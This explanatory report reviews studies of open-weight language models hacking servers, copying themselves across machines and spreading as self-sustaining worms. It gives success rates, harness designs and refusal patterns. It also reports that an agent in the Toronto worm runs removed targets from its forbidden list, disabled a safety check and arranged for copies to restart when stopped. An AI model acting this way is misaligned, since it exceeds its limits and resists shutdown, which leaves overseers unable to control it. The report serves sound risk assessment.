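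Critics also objected that AISLE had done the hardest part of the work for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received the relevant code and hints about what to look for. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had searched whole programs. Fort replied that AISLE's full system has found real flaws, but that system uses a range of models, so its record is weak evidence of what small ones can do. Fort's article itself cautions that the tests do not show open models discovering and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

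Commercial tests of GLM-5.2 also suggest that the software around a model, called a harness, matters. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a flaw-finding test by the security company Semgrep, whose own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. In a test by another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's harness. Both the model and the harness differed in each comparison, so their effects can't be separated.

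The Fudan study comes closer to separating them because all 19 models used the same harness, with the same tools and instructions. The best model succeeded about six times as often as the worst, so the model clearly matters a great deal. But the failures partly support the Toronto group. Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of them to tools that could not do what the task required, and 42% to models using the tools badly. Better tools might prevent many failures of the first kind, but the second kind depends more on the model.

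Qwen3-32B broke into dozens of servers using a plain harness, so the older view that small models cannot hack is wrong. The claim that a harness can largely replace a bigger model remains unproven. Testing this would require running small and large models against the same machines, each with both a plain harness and an elaborate one.

### Why a score is not a success rate on the internet

The Fudan and Toronto researchers both put at least one exploitable flaw on every target. Their results therefore measure how often a model gets into a machine that is known to be vulnerable. The success rate on machines chosen at random would be that rate multiplied by the share of machines that have such a flaw. If one in a hundred did, a 44% success rate would fall to 0.44%, or one break-in for about every 227 machines tried. The share varies greatly between kinds of device, and neither study was designed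 to measure it.

The choice of flaws also helps the model. Luo and colleagues kept only flaws that gave an intruder full control and that they could reproduce reliably. The standard toolkit already contained working exploits for many of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw published after its training data ended by finding the matching exploit in that toolkit. Old flaws are realistic targets, as Conficker showed, but success against them is weak evidence that a model could break into well-maintained computers.

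None of these tests included people trying to stop the attack. The Toronto network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and the Fudan servers had no decoys. Such defences would presumably lower the scores, but these tests don't measure by how much.

The Fudan group reset both the attacking and the target machine after each try, so a failed attempt did little to hurt the model's later chances. On a real server, a failed attempt might crash the vulnerable program or alert the owner, and the model might not get a second chance. Scores also depend on how much text the testers let a model process. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. A small model on a slow hijacked machine would take much longer to process ten million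 tokens.

Other features of the tests could make open models look weaker than they are. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it didn't tune its setup to them, and the Fudan harness was deliberately simple. A low success rate can also be enough for a program that tries very many machines, as Mirai did with its list of factory passwords. But a short script can try passwords without a language model. A model would be most useful on machines that such scripts can't enter, but the small models that could run on ordinary hijacked hardware are the least reliable at breaking into those.

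## Has an open model broken into a machine and copied itself there?

Yes, an open model has done this under laboratory conditions. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, broke into a server prepared for the test and set up a working copy of itself there in 16 of 48 runs. The server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, but nobody helped the model. In earlier experiments on copying, the model was given access to the second machine and didn't have to break in.

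### Copying without breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University, the group that later tested hacking on 300 servers, published an early and widely reported experiment in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they counted a copy as successful if it worked like the original, stayed running and was separate from it. They gave two open models ten tries each. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in five and Qwen2.5-72B in nine, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*

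Three months later the group extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The agent ran in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves much like a separate machine, and had to set up a copy of itself in a second container on the same server. Its instructions included the address of a login service and the passkey. Once the agent logged in, the service gave it the second container, with an 80 GB graphics processor.

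The agent then had to transfer its weights and harness, install the software they needed, and start both. The researchers deliberately left some items off the list of required software, so the agent had to notice what was missing. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model and harness were both running and the copy replied to a greeting. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones had two hours.

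Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten tries. Qwen2.5-32B and a 123-billion-parameter version of Mistral Large each succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general test of ability, tended to succeed more often, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B began with a vague three-part plan and filled in the details over 32 steps as it gathered information about how its own software worked.

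These results conflicted with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found their own models unable to do most of the work. Pan and colleagues thought this was because the companies' harnesses had failed to bring out what the models could do. The tasks also differed, since the companies had asked their agents to install a small open model, Mistral-7B, while the Fudan agents had to install themselves. Pan and colleagues considered their version more serious because a full copy could copy itself again.

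The Fudan test did not require a break-in, because the agent already had a key to the second machine. The agent's own files also included scripts for starting the model. The 70% success rate for Qwen2.5-32B therefore measures how well the model could install itself on suitable hardware that it was allowed to use. In some harder tests by the same group, models sometimes succeeded on machines with missing tools, restricted network access or too little disk space. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* also describes a run in which a model copied itself and told the copy to make another.

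RepliBench, AISI's set of tests, covers a wider range of skills but tests them separately. AISI ran seven leading models on 20 task families. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest version of each task. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries would score just above 50%.

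In AISI's RepliBench tests, models did poorly at passing identity checks, getting weights past realistic security, and setting up robust copies that kept running. Only the last of these weaknesses matters for an open model on hijacked computers. One task required a copy to make a further copy, but AISI never tested whether a model could break in, install itself and repeat the process in a single run.

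The last of these tests, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), was much easier. Eight models each tried five small jobs: duplicating a program file, starting a second process, keeping a process running in the background, scheduling a program to start again, and copying a file into a neighbouring container. They succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GLM-4.5 completed all five jobs.

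The containers had 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, far too little to hold any of these models' weights. The agents copied only program code, while the models ran elsewhere. SOCK is therefore mostly a test of routine system administration. Its overall score is also hard to interpret because it depends heavily on speed and resource use. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but came last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first.

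### The Palisade experiment

Air and colleagues tested the break-in and the copying as one task. Most of their runs used two containers joined by an isolated network. One held the agent and the model's weights, and the other held a web application with a single flaw. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second machine and set up a working copy there, but did not describe the flaw. The agent then worked alone, using standard Linux tools. The team ran more than 1,000 such experiments with 22 versions of the prompt.

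The team built four web applications. One had a login check that an outsider could get around, two treated users' text as commands, and one didn't check what its users were allowed to do. Such flaws are common in real software, but the team chose easy examples. The main comparison between models used only the application with the faulty login check.

The open models used two agents. The first broke in and started the second, which did the copying. The second agent began with an almost empty prompt, so the record of the break-in did not fill its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Closed models have larger context windows, so a single agent did everything. The harnesses for the open models were ordinary programming assistants that the team had not adapted to the task, and the models had no extra training for it.

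Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two H100 data-centre processors. The three smaller models ran on one A100, an older processor that also has 80 GB of memory and rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The team tracked eight milestones in each run, four for the break-in and four for the copying.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 59 | 124 | 31 | 26 |
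| Model refused | 11 | 77 | 0 | 1 |
| Remaining runs | 48 | 47 | 31 | 25 |
| Found the application | 48 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Obtained login details | 28 | 34 | 27 | 10 |
| Logged in | 28 | 31 | 26 | 9 |
| Gained full control | 28 | 30 | 25 | 9 |
| Found the model files | 27 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Copied the weights | 27 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Started the model | 16 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Copy answered | 16 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
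| Success rate without refusals | 33% | 19% | 13% | 0% |
| Success rate in all runs | 27% | 7% | 13% | 0% |

Qwen3.6-27B failed mostly at obtaining login details and at starting the copied model. It never obtained the login details in 20 of its 48 runs. In the other 28, it logged in and gained full control, because the account already had administrator rights. It then copied its weights in 27 of those 28 runs, but in 11 of those it could not get the copied model started.

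The 122B and newer 35B models had more trouble passing the job from the first agent to the second. The 122B model started a second agent in only 15 of the 30 runs where it gained full control, and the newer 35B model did so in 10 of 25. Whenever either model copied its weights, the copy worked.

According to Air and colleagues, failures after the second agent had started usually came from running out of room for text or from slow transfers, not from a lack of ability. But a program on hijacked hardware would face the same problems, since a machine with less memory has less room for text and a home internet connection would make slow transfers more common.

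Surprisingly, the 27B model did better than one with more than four times as many parameters. This may be due to chance or to the different harnesses the two models used. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 22% to 47% for the 27B model and 10% to 33% for the 122B model. If the difference is real, it may be because the 27B model is newer or because it uses all its parameters for every token, while the 122B model uses only 10 billion.

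### Refusals

The success rates usually quoted, including the 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes the most difference for the 122B model, which refused 62% of the time. Its success rate drops from 19% to 7% when refusals are counted as failures.

The rate that excludes refusals is more useful for judging what a criminal could do, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Using it means assuming that the refused runs would otherwise have succeeded about as often as the rest, which is hard to check because the prompts varied. For an unmodified model, the rate across all runs is the better guide, because a copy that refuses to continue makes no further copies.

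The refusals were also erratic. The 122B model refused in none of 114 runs on a second application, then in 327 of 421 runs at the next stage. Air and colleagues suspected that many of these refusals were caused by the application's name, which appeared in the prompt, so they built another application with a different name. If refusals depend on such details, they can't be relied on to stop a model from spreading.

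### Newer models got better at copying

The team also tested six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of themselves.

| Model | Released | Refused | Gained full control | Copied the weights | Copy answered | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 37 of 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
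| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 35 of 36 | 35 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 45 of 47 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 77 of 85 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 34 of 36 | 29 | 12 | 33% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and that of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in seven. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, a business-school technologist who builds AI systems, called this trend the really new part of the study.

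The later models did better because they could move a very large file, install the software it needed and get the copied model to answer. Better hacking did not explain the improvement, since Claude Opus 4 had already gained full control in every run and GPT-5 in nearly every run. Because the break-in was so easy, the experiment could not show how much the models' hacking had improved.

Air and colleagues present the closed models' results as an estimate of how well open models could do once they catch up. They also point out that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of runs, but the two models had different tasks. GPT-5.4 worked alone and had to install an unfamiliar 119 GB model. Qwen3.6-27B had a second agent to help, and it copied a much smaller model that was already running on its own machine. Qwen3.6-27B obtained the login details in only 58% of runs, while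 GPT-5.4 did so every time, but Qwen3.6-27B turned 57% of its break-ins into working copies, compared with 35% for GPT-5.4.

Two of the Qwen models allow a fairer comparison across generations because they have the same number of parameters and ran on the same hardware. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control in 36% of runs and never produced a copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gained full control in 81% and produced four copies in 31 runs. The difference in copies could be due to chance, but the difference in break-ins is probably too large to be. At least in this family, a small model got much better at breaking into an easy target without getting larger.

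Success on AISI's own replication tests also rose, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to figures that Air and colleagues quote.

### Copies that make copies

To test whether a copy could continue the process, the team saved the exact state of a machine after a successful run and used it to start an attack on a new machine with a different flaw. They called each step a hop. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, without refusals.

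| | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Gained full control | 30 | 107 | 90 |
| Started a second agent | 15 | 57 | 29 |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Copy answered | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Success rate | 19% | 9% | 6% |

Air and colleagues conclude that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities. In break-ins, the copies did gain full control more often than the original had, though perhaps because the later flaws were easier. But they were less successful at copying themselves. The original turned 30% of its break-ins into working copies, compared with 9% at the second hop and 7% at the third. The weights were the same, so the model itself was no less capable. Each copy may have been installed slightly worse than the one before, or the new machines may have been harder to set up.

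The refusals make this decline less certain. The model refused most runs at the first hop and none at the second, so the first-hop runs it attempted may not be comparable to the second-hop runs. If refusals count as failures, the first hop succeeded 7% of the time and the second 9%.

In most of these experiments, the researchers' software started the agent at each new hop. Multiplying the three success rates gives a chance of about one in 930 that a single line of copies would get through all three hops, assuming that the hops are independent and nothing is refused. In another version, the second agent had to start the next attack itself once the copy was working. The 122B model did this in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16.

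The most realistic demonstration used rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The team started Qwen3.6-27B in Canada with one prompt and did not intervene again. The model broke into the American machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to the machine in India. Each of the three target machines had a different security flaw. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was running and could have continued.

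This was a single chain, so it does not show how often such chains succeed. At the 33% rate from the container tests, three hops in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. But the chain does show that the result did not depend on containers, since a small model repeated the whole process on separate machines connected by the public internet. According to The Decoder, the team wrote that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved within one region, and that this would make a rogue agent a legal nightmare to shut down.

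For a few copies, the agent downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of transferring them from the attacking machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. Downloading avoids sending a huge file out of the first hijacked machine, but in most successful runs the agent copied the weights directly.

Air and colleagues believe they were the first to show a model hacking a machine and then replicating itself there. The earlier Fudan chain doesn't contradict their claim, because it involved no hacking. In June 2026, a month after their study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also combined hacking with self-replication, on a simulated network of varied machines.

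### How much do the easy conditions matter?

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly considered the research valuable but expected a much less frightening result in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of the study's authors, said the world was fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

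Air and colleagues accept many of the criticisms, including that each target had one simple flaw and that real web applications rarely leave a server's login details where an intruder can read them. An attacker who gets into a real application usually needs several more steps to control the server it runs on. They reply that hacking ability is improving anyway, and that their main contribution is to show what happens after the break-in.

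This defence of the copying results is reasonable, because once a model has full control of a server, installing itself is much the same job however it got in. Qwen3.6-27B turned 57% of its break-ins into working copies, and that figure is a better guide to real servers than its overall rate of 33%. However, the exposed login details also helped with the copying, since an ordinary login is a convenient way to send large files.

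The Fudan group's test on 300 servers gives a better idea of the break-in rate. Qwen3-32B got into 23% of them, with three tries at each. If a model broke in that often and then copied itself as reliably as Qwen3.6-27B, it would succeed on about 13% of such servers. This figure is rough because it combines results from two models, and because being able to run commands on a server does not always mean having full control of it. It suggests that more realistic flaws would make the success rate considerably lower, but not zero. However, all 300 servers had a known flaw, and nobody was defending them.

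The lack of defences is a more serious objection. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that most of the agent's work consisted of standard intrusion steps familiar to malware researchers. Experts quoted in the article also expected transferring such large files to stand out on a monitored network.

Air and colleagues answer that large model files are common on servers used for AI work, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because that median covers all kinds of intrusion, including many that are much less conspicuous. A model that fills a disk and occupies an expensive processor interferes with the owner's work, so the owner might investigate the same day. Automatic defences could also stop the break-in before any copying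 began. The experiment had neither a defender nor an owner using the machine, so it doesn't show how much difference they would make.

Watkins also argued that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware to replicate at present. That may be right, but it doesn't apply to a 27B model that runs on one processor.

The agents also did not have to search for suitable servers, which Air and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Even in the chain across four countries, the researchers had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next one. The agents' success rates apply only after a model has found a vulnerable machine with a large enough graphics processor.

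They acknowledge that few servers on the internet have such processors, but expect the number to grow and capable models to become smaller. They also describe Qwen3.6-27B as running on consumer-grade hardware, because it is below the limit of about 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI gives for the best gaming cards. But all its successful runs used data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory. On a gaming card, it would have to run with rounded weights and less memory for text. It often failed because it ran out of room for text even with 80 GB, so its success rate may be lower than 33% on a gaming computer.

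## Can such a program keep spreading for days without help?

A worm directed by an open-weight model has kept spreading for seven days without an operator, on a network that researchers built for the purpose. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* came out on 2 June 2026, from a group at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (a Canadian AI research centre), the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. It reports 15 such runs, in which the worm copied itself to an average of 20 of 33 machines. But the model ran on the researchers' own processors throughout, so the experiment does not show a model running on hijacked hardware.

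### Two kinds of hijacked machine

Few computers can run a capable model, so a worm that had to install one on every machine would soon run out of machines to infect. The Toronto group therefore separated the model from the harness. Their model needs a graphics processor with up to 80 GB of memory, while the harness can run on much weaker machines. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it tries to install both. On a weaker machine it installs only the harness, which sends queries over the network to a machine that has the model and acts on the answers. A hijacked printer can therefore attack its neighbours even though it could never run the model. The worm still needs at least one powerful machine, as The Star reported in *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026).

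The test network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines: 20 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows machines, four machines that imitated small devices (a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor), and five Linux machines that represented computers with graphics processors. Each had at least one planted weakness, either a published software flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. Every machine could contact every other. The worm started from one attacking machine and had no information about what the others ran or what weaknesses they had, though the researchers supplied a login for at least two.

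### Results of the 15 runs

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the machine's weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a copy there | 20.4 | 62% |

The copies made further copies. Runs reached an average of 5.1 generations, counting the first infected machines as generation one, and two runs reached seven. The worm could alter its own software, including the part that kept its records, so the group also inspected every machine from outside for signs of a break-in or a running copy.

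The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but its own numbers, 23.1 out of 33, give 70%. The 73.8% is 23.1 out of 31.3, the share of identified weaknesses that the worm went on to exploit. The paper's 61.8% for copies is correct (20.4 out of 33). A set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs, but allowing for that raises the 70% only to about 71%. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeated the 73.8%, and Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, rounded it to nearly three-quarters. Goldman also described the copies as a "permanent presence", which the experiment did not test.

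Most attempts to take over a machine failed. The paper gives a success rate of 44%, but its results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The higher figure is probably an average of the machines' individual success rates, which gives the easy machines more weight than their few attempts would. Attempts succeeded 15 times out of 15 on one machine and once out of 54 on another.

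The worm succeeded overall because it kept trying, making about 66 attempts in an average run. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try later with a different approach. Failed attempts had no consequences on this network, but the owner of a real server might notice the attack after far fewer attempts.

Conventional software did much of the copying. The model often made errors when it had to set up a new copy by itself, so the researchers wrote tools for the routine parts and left the model to handle whatever went wrong. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. The agents in the Palisade experiment had only standard Linux tools, so the two studies' copying rates aren't comparable.

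The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because it queried the model hundreds of times for each machine. Older worms such as WannaCry, which only had to replay a fixed attack, infected hundreds of thousands of machines within days.

Its growth was also roughly linear at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. Growth would have been exponential, as it was in Mirai's first hours, if each new copy had added as much attacking power as the one before. New copies probably added less because they all shared the same processors, so a copy on a weak machine gave the worm another position to attack from but no extra capacity to run the model. The runs can't provide a reproduction number either, because nobody was trying to remove the copies and there were only 33 machines to infect.

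### How much depended on the graphics processors

During the week-long runs, the five machines that represented computers with graphics processors had no graphics processors of their own. The group owned 30 and wanted to run all 15 experiments at once, so it put the processors in a shared pool outside the test network. This provided two per run, enough to answer about ten requests at a time. When a copy needed the model, its request went back through each machine in the chain of infection to the original attacking machine, which passed it on to the pool.

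In the week-long runs, every request from the worm's copies to the model passed through the original attacking machine, so switching that machine off would have cut them all off from the model at once. The group argues that its worm has no single point of failure, because a copy that loses contact with one model can turn to another. The paper describes a design that would not depend on the original machine, but the long runs did not test it.

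The pool probably also made the worm faster. The researchers acknowledge this and say an attacker who started with a single processor might run into a bottleneck. They maintain that the pool did not inflate the worm's overall success at spreading. That may be true given unlimited time, but these runs ended after seven days, and a slower worm would have reached fewer machines by then.

The researchers tested separately whether the worm could install its own model. They attached real graphics processors to the five machines and gave the agent full access to them, so it did not have to break in. The agent got a model running and started a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts. It started an ordinary copy, without a local model, in 30 of the 32. Most of the difference came from trouble setting up the software that runs the model.

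The two experiments can be combined to estimate what might have happened without the pool. The results for individual machines imply that the worm controlled these numbers in an average run:

| Kind of machine | Number on the network | Controlled in an average run |
|---|---|---|
| Linux servers and workstations | 20 | 13.3 |
| Linux machines representing graphics-processor hosts | 5 | 3.7 |
| Windows machines | 4 | 2.1 |
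| Stand-ins for small devices | 4 | 3.3 |

Before rounding, these add up to 22.5, slightly less than the paper's average of 23.1. If the worm had tried once to install its model on each of the 3.7 graphics-processor hosts and succeeded 68.8% of the time, it would have had between two and three working models by the end of the week. That is about as much processing power as each run drew from the pool, so the pool was a fair substitute for the later days. In the first days, the pool provided more processing power than a worm would have had, because it would have had only the machines it brought with it. The group's scenario assumes that the worm had already hijacked some powerful computers elsewhere.

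The estimate also depends on which machines are on the network. About one in seven counted as having a data-centre or high-end workstation processor, and the worm did better against those than against the network as a whole. On a network without such machines, every copy would have to rely on a machine elsewhere to answer its questions, and would stop working if the connection failed.

The worm took control of the small devices in most runs, but these were virtual machines running a compact version of Linux. A real camera or printer may have too little memory for the harness, or a processor that can't run it.

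### Flaws that the model had never seen

The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on the three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Two of the flaws only help someone who already has limited access to the machine gain full control, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those machines. The third flaw lets an outsider in, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on that machine.

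For the first two flaws, the harness gave the model one document of exploit instructions that were already public. The model had to apply the instructions to the target machine, which is much easier than discovering the flaw or inventing the attack. Even so, the result shows that a model's training date does not limit which flaws it can use. A worm could keep using the same model for years if it kept receiving new information.

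The runs did not test whether the worm could collect that information by itself. Goldman wrote that the worm could read new advisories online in real time, but the test network had no internet connection, so the researchers must have supplied the material. Satori's operators likewise kept supplying their botnet with new flaws to exploit.

According to the paper, a worm like this could use a flaw within hours of its publication, before most organisations have installed a patch. The experiment did not measure how long this would take. Human attackers were already exploiting one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure. For another, somebody published a working exploit before most versions of Linux had a patch, so even a prompt administrator would have been exposed. An AI worm would make these existing gaps more dangerous by exploiting them on many machines without an operator.

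Nicolas Papernot, the Toronto professor who led the work, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that a single software fix can no longer protect devices from the worm. The results support this, because the worm used many weaknesses and exploited common mistakes about as reliably as published flaws. Installing updates does not change a default password or close a service an administrator accidentally left open.

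Defenders can stop a worm without securing every machine. It dies out once each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, so defenders only need to make vulnerable machines scarce enough. Papernot's statement that they would need "a perfectly secure system" therefore goes too far. Patching makes vulnerable machines scarcer, even though no single patch is enough. The group did not compare a well-patched network with a neglected one, so its experiment can't show how much patching would slow the worm. Even though every machine had a weakness, the worm failed to gain full control of about ten of the 33 in an average week.

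### Is each new infection free?

According to the paper's abstract, each additional infection costs the attacker nothing because the worm runs on stolen computing power. The group sees this as a dangerous shift in favour of attackers, since defenders have to pay to protect every machine.

However, ordinary worms already spread at almost no cost to their creators, according to the paper's introduction. Free attacks tailored to each machine could be new. Until now, such attacks have required a skilled person to study each target, so they have mostly been aimed at valuable ones. An AI worm could also tailor attacks to less valuable targets, such as a small firm's neglected server.

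Using stolen processors saves fairly little money. Running two processors for a week takes 336 processor-hours. At $1 to $2 an hour, the rental price that Air and colleagues give for an A100, a run would cost $336 to $672, or about $16 to $33 for each machine that received a copy. This estimate is rough, since two-thirds of the pool consisted of a newer processor that may cost more. Still, a criminal could probably afford to run such a worm on rented hardware. The more important advantage of stolen processors is that no rental company can close the account.

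Stolen processing power is also limited. Each A100 processor in the pool could handle about three requests at once, and each newer one about six. A worm with few processors has to choose which machines to attack first, and time spent on a difficult target delays attacks on the others.

The figure of zero also leaves out the work of building the worm. The University of Toronto's announcement, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* (2026), describes the people who could do this cheaply as "highly skilled hackers". Because the group supplied the processors for the week-long runs, the claim about cost is inferred from the worm's design, not measured in the experiment.

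### A week without an operator

The runs show that a program built around a fairly small open model can stay active for a week without human direction. This was not obvious beforehand, because agents, especially those built on open models, had struggled with long jobs. In the Toronto worm, the harness kept notes for the model and moved it on when it got stuck. New copies also received information from the copies that had launched them, so the failure of one copy did not end the run.

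The worm sometimes overcame problems that nobody had prepared it for. On one machine, a mistake by the researchers stopped it from downloading software. The worm worked out the cause and found another way to get what it needed.

The agent also bypassed some of the researchers' restrictions. The worm's software included a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, and several times the agent removed its next target from the list. It also removed a safety check that was preventing new copies from starting. The researchers had anticipated something like this and enforced the real limits from outside the virtual machines, where the agent had no access, and those limits held.

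In two runs, the agent arranged for a copy to restart automatically if somebody stopped it. Its instructions did not include this step, and the researchers think the agent inferred it from the general aim of keeping a copy running. They removed these arrangements when they found them, so the runs don't show how long such a copy would have lasted.

In one run, which the group left out of its results, the researchers had mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The agent found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, passed them on to its new copies, and started a second wave.

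The incident shows that a worm gains a lot from finding a network's master passwords, and that an incomplete clean-up may achieve little. But it is a poor guide to a real clean-up, because the researchers stopped the copies without changing the passwords, whereas a company's security staff would normally change them.

### Would it work on a real network?

Security specialists disagreed about how alarming the results are. Gary McGraw, head of the AI security non-profit Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the worm was "bigger than Mythos" because it needed only an ordinary open model that keeps looking for weaknesses until it finds one. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but did not work on it, called it a wake-up call, according to Mogensen. Page (2026) noted in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that others saw no cause for panic.

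The main criticism is that the test had no defenders. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had made a similar objection to the Palisade experiment, pointed out that the worm spread among deliberately vulnerable machines, while companies have monitoring, login barriers and other obstacles that could change the outcome dramatically. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, told The New York Times that AI systems are unpredictable and clumsy, and that their odd behaviour can set off defences.

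The group's own results partly support Lahav. The worm failed in about two-thirds of its attempts, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. The researchers reply that they chose not to make the worm stealthy, and that a criminal could choose otherwise. That is a fair reason not to treat the visible traces as a permanent weakness, but nobody has tested whether a stealthier version would get past defenders.

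O'Reilly also objected that a worm using its own model has to move very large files around a network, and that defenders could spot the unusual traffic. O'Reilly expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller. In the week-long runs, the copies exchanged questions and answers with a model that never moved, so the main results don't include the file transfers, the step most likely to attract attention.

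Real networks are also more varied and disorderly than the test network. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of TrustNet, told TechTarget that inconsistent configurations, old systems and security tools make it harder for a worm to spread on a real network than in a laboratory. He thinks attackers are more likely, in the near term, to use AI for individual parts of an attack. But disorder can also help a worm. Mike Wilkes, the security chief of Aikido Security, said large companies tend to have old systems, exceptions to their own rules and devices that nobody manages, where known flaws and weak passwords survive.

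The Toronto network was more realistic than Palisade's in having several operating systems and many kinds of weakness. But it was unusually easy for a worm to spread through. Any machine could contact any other, whereas many companies divide their networks into sections. The worm also never had to find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

On the open internet, the worm would constantly have to dismiss secure machines. If one machine in a hundred were vulnerable and the worm spent as long on each secure machine as it did on those in the test, it would take years to infect as many machines as it did in a week. A worm could presumably dismiss many secure machines much faster, but the experiment does not show how fast, or how often it would dismiss a vulnerable one by mistake.

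The researchers state most of these limits themselves and argue that they show only how immature the prototype is. They still consider their central finding to be that a model that devises attacks, copies itself and takes over processing power forms a process that can sustain itself. They have good evidence for each part, but they did not test all the parts together. The copies that spread for a week did not run on hijacked processors, and the agent that installed its own model did not have to break in first. The Palisade chain across four countries combined breaking in with installing a model, but it lasted under three hours.

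### What the group kept back

The paper omits details that could help someone build a working worm, including the model's name, parts of the harness and some of the tools. The researchers also left out improvements that would only have made the worm harder to notice. Before publication, they consulted the university and informed several Canadian government bodies.

Papernot said it was important to understand the threat in a controlled setting before criminals worked it out. Wilkes assumes that some attackers have already started. If so, withholding the details gives defenders time but does not prevent such a worm.

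The secrecy also makes the claims harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how much of the worm's success came from the model and how much from the harness. The group plans to publish its test network and is working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the worm. Those researchers could then run an experiment that hasn't been done yet, in which the model runs on the machines it has hijacked while somebody tries to remove it.

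## Is there enough hijackable hardware to run a model?

Millions of household devices are easy to hijack, but each has too little memory for a capable model. Servers that could run one well are much scarcer. Zhou and Freeman tried to get around the memory limit by splitting a single model across 15 cheap television boxes. The model worked, but it would have needed more than seven hours to write 10,000 tokens.

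### Servers with graphics processors

Palisade Research used a data-centre processor even for Qwen3.6-27B, and expected suitable servers to be hard to find outside the laboratory. Most servers have no such processor, because websites, email and databases don't need one.

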